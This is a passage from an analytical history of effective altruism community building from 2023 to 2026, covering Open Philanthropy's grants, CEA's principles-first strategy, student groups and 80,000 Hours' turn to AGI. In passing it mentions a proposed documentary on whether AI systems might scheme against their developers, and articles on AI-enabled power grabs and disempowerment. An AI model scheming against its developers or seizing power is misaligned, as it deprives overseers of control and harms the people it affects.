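| Open Philanthropy should start a separate programme for EA as such | 5 agreed (6 to 9), 2 disagreed (2 to 4), 1 neutral |

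The most concrete recommendation was to change one of the three EA Global conferences that CEA ran each year. Members mostly wanted to do this to learn from the attempt, and they agreed less about whether it would make a good permanent change. The three people who preferred conferences on particular causes also opposed ending EA Globals, presumably because they thought an EA conference was better than none.

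Members rated the damage from FTX between 3 and 6, with an average of 4.5, on a scale where 5 was moderate and 10 was catastrophic. They voted firmly to keep using the name, so they probably did not think it was beyond repair.

In their answers on honesty, six of the eight thought that much EA outreach problematically understated its concern with existential risk, even though most of the group ran or funded such outreach. This was evidence that Zabel's colleagues shared the worry she had expressed in her memo.

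Five people wanted Open Philanthropy to create a separate programme for EA itself that would judge community building by the value of its principles instead of by how many people it sent into longtermist work. If Open Philanthropy had done this with a substantial budget, CEA would have had a funder with reasons for supporting community building similar to its own. CEA's later grants continued to come from Zabel's old team.

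All this is evidence about what senior people believed, not about which kind of outreach works. Most of the eight respondents came from the main funder or from organisations it funded, and the few facts they collected concerned EA's reputation. Their agreement still mattered because together they influenced much of the movement's money and its largest programmes.

Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was already moving towards fields such as AI safety when the group met. The team expected to spend proportionally more on those fields and less on EA, though it still planned to invest meaningfully in EA and had not settled how far to go. CEA, partly at Open Philanthropy's prompting, was looking into making one of its large events the following year about existential risk.

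### An objection from New York

An organiser from EA NYC, the movement's New York group, welcomed the account of the group's work but saw a risk in how the funder might carry out its plan. Open Philanthropy could pay established organisations to run new programmes on existential risk, or it could let new specialist organisations replace them. The organiser feared the second. CEA's events team, she argued, would run a better existential risk conference than a group founded for the purpose. (A regional EA group likewise has local contacts and experience that a new AI safety group in the same city would need years to build.)

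She also noticed that nobody in the working group ran a local group. Her own team dealt directly with hundreds of people at different stages of involvement, which had given her a very different view of the value of cause-specific work.

Her point about skills is strong for conferences, where booking venues and matching attendees take much the same skills whatever the subject. It is weaker for technical training, because MATS needs experienced AI researchers as mentors and a regional EA group has no particular advantage in finding them. Open Philanthropy kept funding CEA and its conferences, but gave its largest AI field-building grants to specialists.

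### A new name for the team

During 2023 the Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team was renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Barnes mentioned the new name on 27 November, but grant descriptions suggest that the change came around the middle of the year. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)* describes an April 2023 grant as part of work to grow and empower "the EA community". Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, June 2023)* refers to "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Staff may have written either description some time after the award.

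Open Philanthropy said the renamed team aimed to increase the number of people trying to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI, mainly by finding and supporting people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". This description does not cover someone who takes an EA course and goes into global health, however much good that person does.

The new name described the team's motive more accurately than the old one, but it makes the grant records harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy applied the new label to old grants, including money it gave CEA in 2017. Its records also use the label for a $600,000 grant to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Anyone who counts everything under "global catastrophic risks" as specialised work will therefore overstate the shift.

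### Two calls replace one

The clearest change in what the team asked for came in August 2024, when it replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new calls, one for transformative AI and one for programmes and events on global catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics.

In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal invited projects that would help new people enter the field, support those already in it, or contribute to public discussion of what AI might do. They cited BlueDot's courses, MATS and the ML4Good bootcamps as training they had already funded. They thought there was more room for new programmes in neglected areas, such as the security of AI companies' models and the governance of computing power. Their hypothetical projects included a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a reading group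 for engineers in New York and a documentary about whether AI systems might scheme against their developers.

The other call listed effective altruism alongside biosecurity, forecasting and the use of AI to improve reasoning. It gave EA Global and Condor Camp, a summer programme on existential risk for Brazilian students, as examples of events the team had funded. It covered courses, fellowships, conferences and similar activities, while the AI call also covered groups, books, videos, websites and career advice.

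In 2021 a principles-first summer school and an AI workshop had been examples of the same kind of outreach. Now there were two calls for applications, one for AI and another in which EA was one of several subjects. The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, since the team told applicants that their choice of call was unlikely to affect the outcome, and anyone whose project fitted neither could use a general application. EA organisers could still get grants, but the team was asking for more kinds of AI project and describing them in much more detail.

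Open Philanthropy made a similar division in its funding for university groups. It had been paying student organisers of both EA and AI safety groups through one fellowship. At the end of 2024 it began handing its funding of EA university groups over to CEA, which had run a similar scheme before 2022, and continued to fund AI safety groups itself. It also stopped paying stipends to part-time undergraduate organisers of either kind of group, although it would still pay for their events and retreats.

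The team said that neither change reflected a lower opinion of student groups. It considered CEA better placed to support EA organisers, since CEA already mentored them and ran their retreats, and it wanted to spare students from defending their pay to newcomers. This explanation is plausible, and moving the funding to another budget did not in itself reduce it. But after the changes, the team chose AI safety groups directly, while its support for EA groups depended on a grant to another organisation.

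### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures, which pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, decided to stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". It said these made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it did not close any whole programme. It explained that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin and that they wanted to pursue fewer strategies, with more confidence in each. It did not attribute the decision to any failure by the grantees, and it acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

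The best-known funding withdrawals were from work on wild animals, invertebrates and the possible moral status of digital minds. For community building, the important ones were in the rationality community. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. He said those affected included Lightcone, the student camps SPARC and ESPR, and Czech groups working on AI safety and rationality. He thought an organisation associated with an unwelcome area could lose support for all its work, however cost-effective the rest was.

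In 2022 Open Philanthropy had awarded $4.5 million to Lightcone, $4.7 million to ESPR and $700,000 to SPARC, about $9.9 million in total. The withdrawal was not complete, since Epistea, an organisation in Prague, received $326,630 for an AI safety conference in March 2025.

LessWrong and the camps had introduced many people to AI risk, and LessWrong had published much of the writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky that people credited in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. A funder interested only in the number of people entering AI safety would have had reason to keep funding them, so these exits were not simply a shift of money from general work to AI. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures attributed the decision to non-financial burdens, such as the energy it took to follow and defend grants he lacked conviction about.

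Berger warned that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks, and told other donors to expect better opportunities. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had made the problem worse by declining to support his attempts to build a platform for other funders. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He said that when FTX arrived, it had seemed there would be several large funders, and that its failure had made him worry about the problem again.

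In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider digital minds and a few other subjects again. But the 2024 decision had shown that Open Philanthropy's staff could not always get money for projects they valued.

### Sorting the largest grants

The grant records are the best way to check what the team did, but the grants have to be classified first. Here a grant counts as general if its recipient served people interested in several causes, and as AI-specific if its main purpose was work on AI safety. Grants that combined the two, or supported organisations of several kinds, count as mixed.

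Twelve capacity-building awards of at least $5 million between January 2022 and June 2025 sort as follows.

| Award date | Recipient | $ million | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | EA Funds, for regranting | 7.8 | Mixed |
| March 2022 | CEA | 26.0 | General |
| March 2022 | Atlas Fellowship | 5.0 | Mixed |
| August 2022 | CEA, for a coworking space in Harvard Square | 8.9 | Mixed |
| December 2022 | Effective Ventures | 11.4 | Mixed |
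| May 2023 | 80,000 Hours | 5.6 | General |
| June 2023 | CEA | 11.0 | General |
| May 2024 | CEA | 23.2 | General |
| June 2024 | Constellation | 16.8 | AI-specific |
| October 2024 | 80,000 Hours | 6.6 | General |
| April 2025 | FAR.AI, for AI field-building | 6.7 | AI-specific |
| June 2025 | BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | AI-specific |

The mixed grants are hard to split. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* gives only a combined total for the two funds that shared the money. Effective Ventures was a federation whose projects included CEA and 80,000 Hours, and Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support* doesn't show how much each project received. The Atlas Fellowship offered scholarships and a summer programme to promising students without restricting them to one cause.

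Adding up the table gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Type | 2022 to 2023 | January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 42.6 (56%) | 29.8 (38%) |
| Mixed | 33.1 (44%) | 0 |
| AI-specific | 0 | 49.0 (62%) |
| All twelve grants | 75.7 | 78.8 |

The total barely changed between the periods, but AI-specific grants entirely replaced mixed ones. General grants changed less, falling by $12.8 million, though the second period was six months shorter.

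BlueDot's grant in June 2025 accounts for much of this. Before it, general organisations had received $29.8 million in the second period and AI-specific ones $23.4 million. AI-specific grants had replaced the mixed ones, but the general share was still 56%, the same as in 2022 and 2023.

80,000 Hours is the most doubtful entry under "general". It advised people about many causes, but it already put existential risk first, and five members of the working group thought it should say so more plainly. If its two grants in the table are counted as mixed instead, the general share still falls, from 49% in the first period to 29% in the second.

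The $5 million cut-off also leaves out early AI work, such as the $2.0 million Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot in June 2022, which was less than a twelfth of what it gave BlueDot three years later. Counting smaller grants shows the same shift towards AI. Grants under the team's heading totalled roughly $98 million for 2022, and BlueDot's was the only one whose title or recipient was plainly about AI. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten awards from March to June 2025, worth $37.1 million. Seven of these were for AI safety, and they made up 97% of the money, or 89% excluding BlueDot. Four months is a short period, and a single renewal for CEA would have changed the share considerably, but the list has no new grant for general EA work.

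It does include an "exit grant" of $916,374 to Non-Trivial, a programme for young people that had received $1 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy makes such grants when it stops supporting an organisation. The Atlas Fellowship, which received $8.8 million in three grants according to Open Philanthropy, has none after 2023. Broad programmes for talented students had featured prominently in the 2021 call, and two of the largest had now lost Open Philanthropy's support.

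### Money that changes its label

Some of the apparent growth in AI field-building comes from how Open Philanthropy classified its grants. In 2022 it awarded about $5.1 million to MATS through four grants to partner organisations, all under its separate heading for AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists the programme's fourth cohort under capacity building. Someone who looked only at the capacity building heading would see MATS appear after 2022 and mistake it for new spending.

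The categorization of grants remained inconsistent. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists a $2.6 million grant whose description assigns it to AI risk but whose database label is capacity building. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million in May 2024, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4 million in June. If these awards are separate, MATS received $5.8 million for those cohorts, but if one partly replaced the other, it received less. Neither figure is much above the total for 2022, so MATS contributed little to the growth in these years.

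Open Philanthropy also continued to fund AI field-building under the heading of AI risk, with $660,000 for MATS research expenses and $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps. The capacity-building team's budget therefore does not include everything Open Philanthropy spent on training people for AI safety.

Grants to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, grew and changed in purpose. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Coworking Space* describes a $3 million grant in May 2023 for an office where people from about 20 organisations worked on improving the long-run future, which would make it a mixed grant. In June 2024 Constellation received $16.75 million, and Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* mentions AI alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships. That money also covered research, so not all of it was capacity building. A further $3.2 million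 in general support fell under AI risk, and by then Open Philanthropy was describing Constellation as a centre for navigating transformative AI safely.

The twelve grants leave out some general spending that Open Philanthropy filed under a different heading, "Effective Giving & Careers". In early 2025 this included $1.5 million for Generation Pledge, which encourages people who will inherit wealth to give it away, and $251,110 for High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers find effective careers. Any total for the global catastrophic risks team would also leave out these two grants.

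The transfer of EA university groups also makes the grant data misleading. Money that the team once gave to students through a mixed fellowship could later appear as a general grant to CEA, even if the same students received the same amount.

### Did general funding fall?

The steadiest measure is funding for CEA and 80,000 Hours, the two largest general organisations. Together they received $30.3 million in 2022, at least $35.0 million in 2023 and $29.8 million in 2024. These totals cover all their grants for general support and marketing, including those of $5 million or less.

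CEA's part was $26.0 million in 2022, at least $19.1 million in 2023 and $23.2 million in 2024. These figures come mainly from Open Philanthropy's list of grants. The 2023 figure also includes $3.4 million recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, and it is a minimum because it omits a second grant that Open Philanthropy made at the same time. The totals exclude money for CEA's groups team and the $1.45 million that Open Philanthropy paid in 2024 towards CEA's separation from Effective Ventures.

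Support for 80,000 Hours varied more. Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.3 million in 2022, $15.9 million over five grants in 2023 and $6.6 million in 2024, followed by $2.7 million for marketing in February 2025. Funding peaked in 2023, after Zabel's memo and in the year of the working group, so Open Philanthropy kept supporting 80,000 Hours while it rethought its strategy.

On those figures, general funding was roughly level up to 2024, or slightly lower after inflation. But the 2024 figure depends on Open Philanthropy's practice of recording increases to a grant under its original date. In October 2024 it listed CEA's May 2024 grant at $8.95 million, and by April 2025 it listed the same grant at $23.15 million. If the extra $14.2 million belongs to 2025, the two organisations received only $15.6 million in 2024 and $16.9 million in the first half of 2025.

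CEA and 80,000 Hours received $32.5 million between January 2024 and June 2025, or $21.6 million a year. This was about a third less than in 2022 and 2023, when they received about $32.6 million a year. The comparison is rough because a grant can pay for work well beyond the year it was awarded. If CEA's 2022 grant was meant to last two years and its 2024 grant only one, its actual spending could have been much steadier than the grant dates suggest.

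Money for smaller general projects probably fell further. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the Infrastructure Fund $4.9 million on top of its share of the regranting award. Skoglund and Jona reported in 2023 that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy were trying to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy's records for early 2025 list one grant to EA Funds, of $602,000 for operating expenses. A local project that lost an Infrastructure Fund grant could not replace it with money awarded to CEA.

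Figures for the whole movement are consistent with a moderate decline. In the dataset behind *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which combines several funders' grants, the "Meta" category fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024 after inflation. This category covers work that supports the movement instead of a single cause. Funding for animal welfare fell by 23% in the same dataset, so the decline was not unique to community building. These totals include only published grants, and Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others never. Its database may have been missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

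The missing grants could change any of the sums given here. But general funding could have kept growing only if a large part of them were general, and most of what Open Philanthropy published in the spring of 2025 was for AI. Most likely, its general funding held up through 2023 and then fell moderately, while the general share fell by more because spending on AI safety grew so quickly.

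## 2024: the Centre for Effective Altruism stays principles-first

CEA had its own chance to specialise in AI when it looked for a new chief executive. It appointed Zachary Robinson, a former researcher and grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who started in February 2024. In *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), his opening talk at EA Global in London, Robinson said the search committee had been open to someone who would work only on AI. In August he published *CEA will continue to take a “principles-first” approach to EA* (2024), in which he promised to promote the principles of EA above any one cause.

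He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring much more about saving a thousand lives than about saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending the view one already holds. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, without favouring people who are similar to oneself or close by. Recognition of trade-offs means deciding what to do first, because time and money are limited.

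One commenter thought these principles were closer to "applause lights" than to a statement of what CEA would do. The complaint is partly fair, since someone who accepts all four could sincerely run either an introductory EA course or an AI safety course. Robinson therefore needed separate arguments for teaching the principles themselves.

### Robinson's case

Robinson argued first that principles attract people whom a single cause would not, and he used himself as an example. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. At the time, Robinson saw the field as a delusion of privileged technology workers. A job at Open Philanthropy drew him in by letting him ask how to do the most good, at first mainly in global health. He changed his mind about AI safety only after many hours of talking to people who shared his values, many of them vegans who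 gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

Zabel had worried about the opposite kind of person, who would act on the danger from AI but never come to like EA. Robinson accepted that such people exist, so he and Zabel disagree about how many people of each kind there are. He told the London conference that in a Rethink Priorities survey, 73% of respondents said EA's ideas had done more than any particular cause to get them involved. But the survey reached only people already involved in EA.

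His second argument was that people who hold the principles can change their priorities as they learn more. He credited the movement's habits of thought with its early attention to farm animals, pandemics and AI. He thought a community devoted purely to AI safety would be much less able to deal with other problems that new technology might bring, such as the possible sentience of digital minds. He cited the 2019 EA Survey, in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining. That is good evidence that members switch causes, but weaker evidence that the principles made them do it, because newcomers who slowly adopted the opinions of the people around them would produce the same figure.

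Robinson's third argument was that people working on different causes learn from one another. AI safety campaigners had asked experienced animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He doubted that the two groups would have worked together without EA. This supports shared conferences more than any particular introductory course, because the campaigners only needed to meet.

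He also granted four objections:

- The EA community has faults of its own, including a lack of diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest.
- A scandal in one cause can damage the others, and people working on AI may face criticism for not being vegan.
- Some people take the principles too far, by trying to maximise a single thing or by working themselves into ill health.
- One cause may simply be much more important, and an organisation that concentrates on it can build expertise and relationships that a general one lacks.

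Robinson responded to the criticisms of the community by saying that EA should improve and that he knew of no flawless alternative. He did not try to refute the last objection, but said that the movement needed both approaches and that CEA was well suited to the general one because it already had the staff and programmes. That is a reasonable way for CEA to choose its own work, but a funder could not use it to decide how much to spend on each approach. Robinson declined to claim that either was much better than the other, and Zabel could have agreed with most of his position.

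### How general were the programmes?

CEA never promised to give each cause equal time. At the EA Global conferences in 2023, about 43% of the content on the three main stages was about existential risk, 14% about global health and development, and 10% about animal welfare. The other 33% covered questions common to all causes, such as how to compare them. The workshops and meetups held away from the main stages were more cause-general.

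The introductory course was more even. Its first three weeks used global health to show how much charities differ in their impact, and animal welfare to raise the question of whose interests count. The next three weeks were on the long-term future and covered longtermism, the risks from AI and the "most important century" thesis, which holds that transformative AI could make this century decisive for humanity's future. The last weeks dealt with less common causes, thinking for oneself and putting the ideas into practice. The course introduced the main causes, but it gave AI and the long-term future their own weeks and used global health and animal welfare mostly as illustrations.

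CEA also devoted one of its 2024 conferences, in the San Francisco Bay Area, entirely to global catastrophic risks, as the 2023 working group had advised. Robinson gave three reasons: the funder's priorities, interest in trying a conference on particular causes, and the kind of people who usually came to events there. The 2025 Bay Area conference had no such theme, and CEA reported that it was the largest EA Global in the United States since 2022. CEA's events team also supported specialists by helping with two summits on existential security and one on effective giving.

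Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention of any cause, though he sometimes worried that it could get too much. He himself ranked AI well above other existential risks. CEA admitted people to EA Global partly on how well they understood and applied EA principles, and it did not approve or reject EA Forum posts by cause. It still served people interested in any cause, but it clearly favoured AI in the content it chose to feature.

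### A general organisation with a specialist funder

Part of that lean came from CEA's funding. Robinson wrote that most of it came from Open Philanthropy's GCR capacity-building team, and that this limited what CEA could do. He would probably feel it was wrong, for example, to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to show progress on measures the team cared about to get another grant. Robinson hoped to run more events on animals and global health, but expected other funders to be less willing to pay for them.

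CEA depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose May 2024 grant, at its later value of $23.2 million, was larger than CEA's operating costs for 2025. Robinson said he would like CEA's funding to "better reflect a principles-first approach" over time. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy would keep paying from one team's budget or split the cost across several.

Two other influences had the same effect. In an informal survey in 2023, CEA's staff most often chose reducing existential risk as their priority. CEA also deferred to some extent to people in senior roles and to experts on comparing causes. Robinson was ambivalent about this deference because CEA surveys the leaders who attend its invitation-only Meta Coordination Forum and also decides whom to invite. If the leaders rank existential risk first, CEA has a reason to invite more people who work on it, and the next survey will favour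 it more strongly.

He noted that the groups CEA listened to mostly agreed with one another. CEA had chosen people for these meetings partly because they already took such ideas seriously, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some members wanted CEA to follow the whole community's priorities instead. Robinson refused, saying that members have not all thought equally hard about what to prioritise and that CEA exists to improve the world. He called the community CEA's team, "not its customers". One of EA Global's founding organisers objected that CEA holds its central position only because the community entrusted it with that role. Another commenter replied that anybody who dislikes a conference can organise a rival, but that a university usually has enough interested students for only one EA group.

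### The Infrastructure Fund makes the same choice

Eight months before Robinson's announcement, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which CEA did not then run, proposed a similar policy. In *EA Infrastructure Fund’s Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) described the fund's aims as confused. Its managers had to decide, for instance, how much a career in global health was worth compared with one in longtermist work, and donors could not easily judge the results.

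The new plan covered research on comparing causes, general EA groups, and shared tools such as forecasting sites. It excluded groups devoted to AI safety or animal welfare, websites introducing AI safety, and fundraising for global health charities. In 2021 the fund had assessed local groups of every kind. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, now wanted student groups that did more than steer people into longtermism or AI safety.

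One possible measure of success was the number of people who could explain the main disagreements between longtermists and people who prioritise the near term, and between people who focus on helping humans and people who focus on helping animals. Unlike attendance figures, this would test whether people had learned what general courses are supposed to teach.

A commenter pointed out that, under the plan, small projects to build a community around global health might have nowhere to apply for funding. AI and animal projects could apply to specialised funds, but EA Funds' global health fund was not taking applications. Linch Zhang agreed that this gap was the most important short-term problem.

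Parikh was also trying to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied over 80% of its money in 2022. For a while, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, but by early January 2024 donors had unlocked only about $1.5 million of the $3.5 million available. Yet according to Jamie Harris, in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* (2024), by December 2024 the fund was not short of money for projects within its scope and would consider grants of over $500,000. Some people with suitable projects had not known they could apply. The fund therefore needed good applications more than donations, even though it had lost much of its old income.

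The fund's managers said in 2024 that they were happy with the principles-first focus. That focus became less settled after EA Funds joined CEA in July 2025. In CEA's *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026), the new director of EA Funds called the Infrastructure Fund's future focus an open question for its next head. He still described the fund's field as work that strengthens EA as a whole, and he wanted the fund to pay for things that CEA would not prioritise itself.

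### Student groups of two kinds

Nobody has published a count that covers EA and AI safety student groups at the same date. CEA's last detailed census, in 2022, found 150 active EA groups at universities and 25 more that served both a university and its city. The only figures since then are for groups that CEA mentors, which leaves out any that never applied for mentoring. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up to?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reported 63 mentored groups in the spring of 2024 and 66 in the autumn. The number had reached 72 by mid-2026.

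The number of AI safety groups grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, according to *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the experience of 13 of these groups. In summer 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start such groups, found them at 37 of the top 100 US universities.

Many campus AI groups had split off from EA groups and become steadily more independent. At a workshop for about 15 organisers, nine opposed holding joint social events with the campus EA club, and three or four were in favour. Some feared that EA's reputation would hurt their own group's, or that students curious about AI would stay away. Others thought the two clubs helped each other, especially where they shared organisers.

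The clearest sign that AI-focused capacity building displaced the cause-general kind comes from the Netherlands. Replying to Leong (2024) in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, James Herbert reported that about 291 students completed introductory EA courses at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organisers told him that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones. The fall also coincided with the damage from FTX's collapse, so the figures cannot show how many students switched to AI safety. Chris Leong attributed much of the decline in Sydney to students coming to campus less after the pandemic.

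Organisers as well as students moved from EA groups to AI safety. One organiser had run Stanford's EA group, then helped to set up and run AI safety programmes in Boston, and concluded in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that the AI work generally had more impact. A student club depends on a few energetic people, so losing one of them to another club can matter more than losing several ordinary members.

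CEA briefly supported AI safety groups as well as principles-first ones. It tried mentoring AI safety organisers, then spun that work off as Kairos in August 2024 so that it could concentrate on principles-first groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy also handed Kairos its funding for most AI safety groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a single programme that combined the funding and the mentoring. Kairos expanded quickly and announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million, though it also runs research training and workshops.

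Money for EA student groups was modest by comparison. Between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA gave 52 groups a total of $122,077 for food, books and similar expenses, or about $2,300 each. In late 2023 it suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups. It then put extra staff time into ten leading universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (2024) acknowledged that cause-specific groups were flourishing on many campuses. It set each of the ten pilot groups a goal of at least 50 students completing an introductory course each year by 2026–27.

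The pilot groups improved from a low base, with 113 graduates in 2024 and 235 in 2025, or about 24 per group if there were still ten. In June 2026 Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm, who had founded a new network to support EA student groups, wrote that a few groups at leading universities were thriving but many had only one to three committed members. Some universities had no group. Four of CEA's ten pilot universities were among those Reardon and Bluhm most wanted to hear from.

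### Growth in 2025, and its limits

In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, published in March 2025, CEA again ruled out "becoming an AI org". The plan was to make EA grow, repair its public image, broaden its funding and strengthen CEA itself. CEA had deliberately not tried to grow in 2024, when it cut its spending by 24%. Part of the saving came from conferences, where the cost per attendee fell from about $900 to $600, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

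Participation in most of CEA's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024. For 2025, CEA aimed to increase the number of people at each stage of involvement by 7.5 to 10%, and achieved 20 to 25%, according to *CEA is growing again* (2026) by CEA's Angelina Li.

| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| EAGx and similar regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
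| Graduates of CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Graduates of introductory courses at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Graduates of introductory courses at other mentored groups | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| EA Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

Student groups in the two programmes together had about 23% more graduates while AI safety groups were still spreading. Students' interest in AI had evidently not eliminated demand for general courses, at least where CEA put in extra effort.

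Some of the growth made up for earlier declines. If participation had fallen by 10% in each of the two previous years, it would have needed to rise by 23% to return to where it started. The widest group, people exploring EA, rose from 47,000 to 58,000, but most of them had done no more than read three pages of a website. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and his chief of staff reported that CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis while participation grew.

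The most advanced group, recent participants in CEA's programmes who hold jobs that CEA recognises as high-impact, grew from about 2,250 to 2,700. Li warned that this measure was unfinished and missed contributions such as donations, and that CEA had estimated part of the year's data after a data supplier had problems. CEA did not work directly on increasing this group in 2025, so the rise may be due more to earlier years' programmes.

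None of these counts shows which causes people chose or whether they had learned to compare them. A principles-first organisation that measures itself by jobs has to decide which jobs count, so its views about causes affect the results. *Moving on from the EA Forum* expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to start covering finding out how to do the most good, as well as getting people to act on it.

CEA made less progress on its own funding. Its main step was the merger with EA Funds, whose Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. That money goes to work on animals, not to CEA's courses or conferences. CEA also planned to hire fundraisers in 2026, mainly to raise money for EA Funds rather than for CEA's own running costs.

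## March 2025: 80,000 Hours narrows to AI

80,000 Hours came close to becoming an AI organisation in March 2025, the same month that CEA again ruled out becoming one. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Niel Bowerman, a member of the 2023 working group, had been chief executive since January 2024.

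The change mainly affected how staff would spend their time. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already prioritized it. After the change, 80,000 Hours would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and would put less effort into building the EA community.

80,000 Hours kept its older articles and podcast episodes online, though it might promote them less, and its job board would still list some roles in other causes. It did not advise everyone to work on AI. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still linked to pages on factory farming, global health and climate change, next to a prominent link to AI careers.

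### The reasons

80,000 Hours thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI. People could still influence those laws and norms, and 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people do so.

One commenter objected to 80,000 Hours using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus as evidence about AGI. An AI model could meet the question's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. It would not have to stay on a task for weeks or learn new tasks as quickly as people do. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said it had cited the forecast to show how far expectations had moved.

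Another commenter preferred a 2022 forecasting tournament, which had given less reason to expect drastic change soon. A staff member replied that the Metaculus forecast had since moved from about 2057 to 2030 and drew on over 1,500 forecasters, compared with about 30 expert forecasters in the tournament. The change in the Metaculus forecast is good evidence that opinion had shifted, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do most people's jobs, because the forecast uses the definition the first commenter had criticised.

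The version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on 80,000 Hours' own site also referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, when the organisation changed this to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

These reasons support spending more time on AI, but they don't show that almost no time should go to anything else. To justify spending so little time on other topics, 80,000 Hours said it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. It called the decision a bet that might fail.

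### What changed in each programme

Staff were to judge new work by asking, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" An article on engineered pandemics could pass this test, because AI might help someone design a pathogen. An article on using chatbots to write job applications would probably fail, even though it is about AI. Staff still had to use their judgement in harder cases, such as a podcast guest from another field who would attract a large audience.

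The effect on each programme depended on how much time covering other causes took away from AI. Listing an animal welfare job hardly delays listing AI jobs, but a writer who spends a month on animal welfare has a month less for AI.

80,000 Hours added a section on AI to its website and published new articles on the misuse of AI, on power grabs that AI might make possible, and on "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles. It told readers not to expect new articles on subjects unrelated to AI for the foreseeable future.

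The podcast would also shift towards AI. Only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main feed in 2024 were about AI, but the team now expected about 80% to be over the next two years. At the 2024 rate of production, that would cut episodes on other subjects from about 26 a year to about eight, although the team also hoped to produce more episodes overall. One listener argued that an interview about insects had brought the subject attention and support that would not otherwise have gone to AI. The podcast team said that it was very sad to be covering invertebrates, wild animals and global health less, but that its past output had not matched its sense of urgency.

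A new video programme, whose head started in February 2025, focused on AI from the beginning.

Advisers were already prioritizing people interested in AI. They now set a higher bar for accepting applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to promising people who had not applied. The number of calls per 100 applications had already fallen from 31 in 2020 to 25 in 2022 and 14 in 2024, as applications grew tenfold to 9,444. In early 2026 the four advisers were aiming for about 300 calls a quarter, or 1,200 a year, compared with 1,317 in 2024.

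Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, said it would raise its bar mainly for global health, animal welfare and climate roles. Staff would spend less time looking for such jobs and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, so they might miss openings at less established organisations. Barnes still counted biosecurity, nuclear security and some work on EA itself as relevant to a world with short AI timelines.

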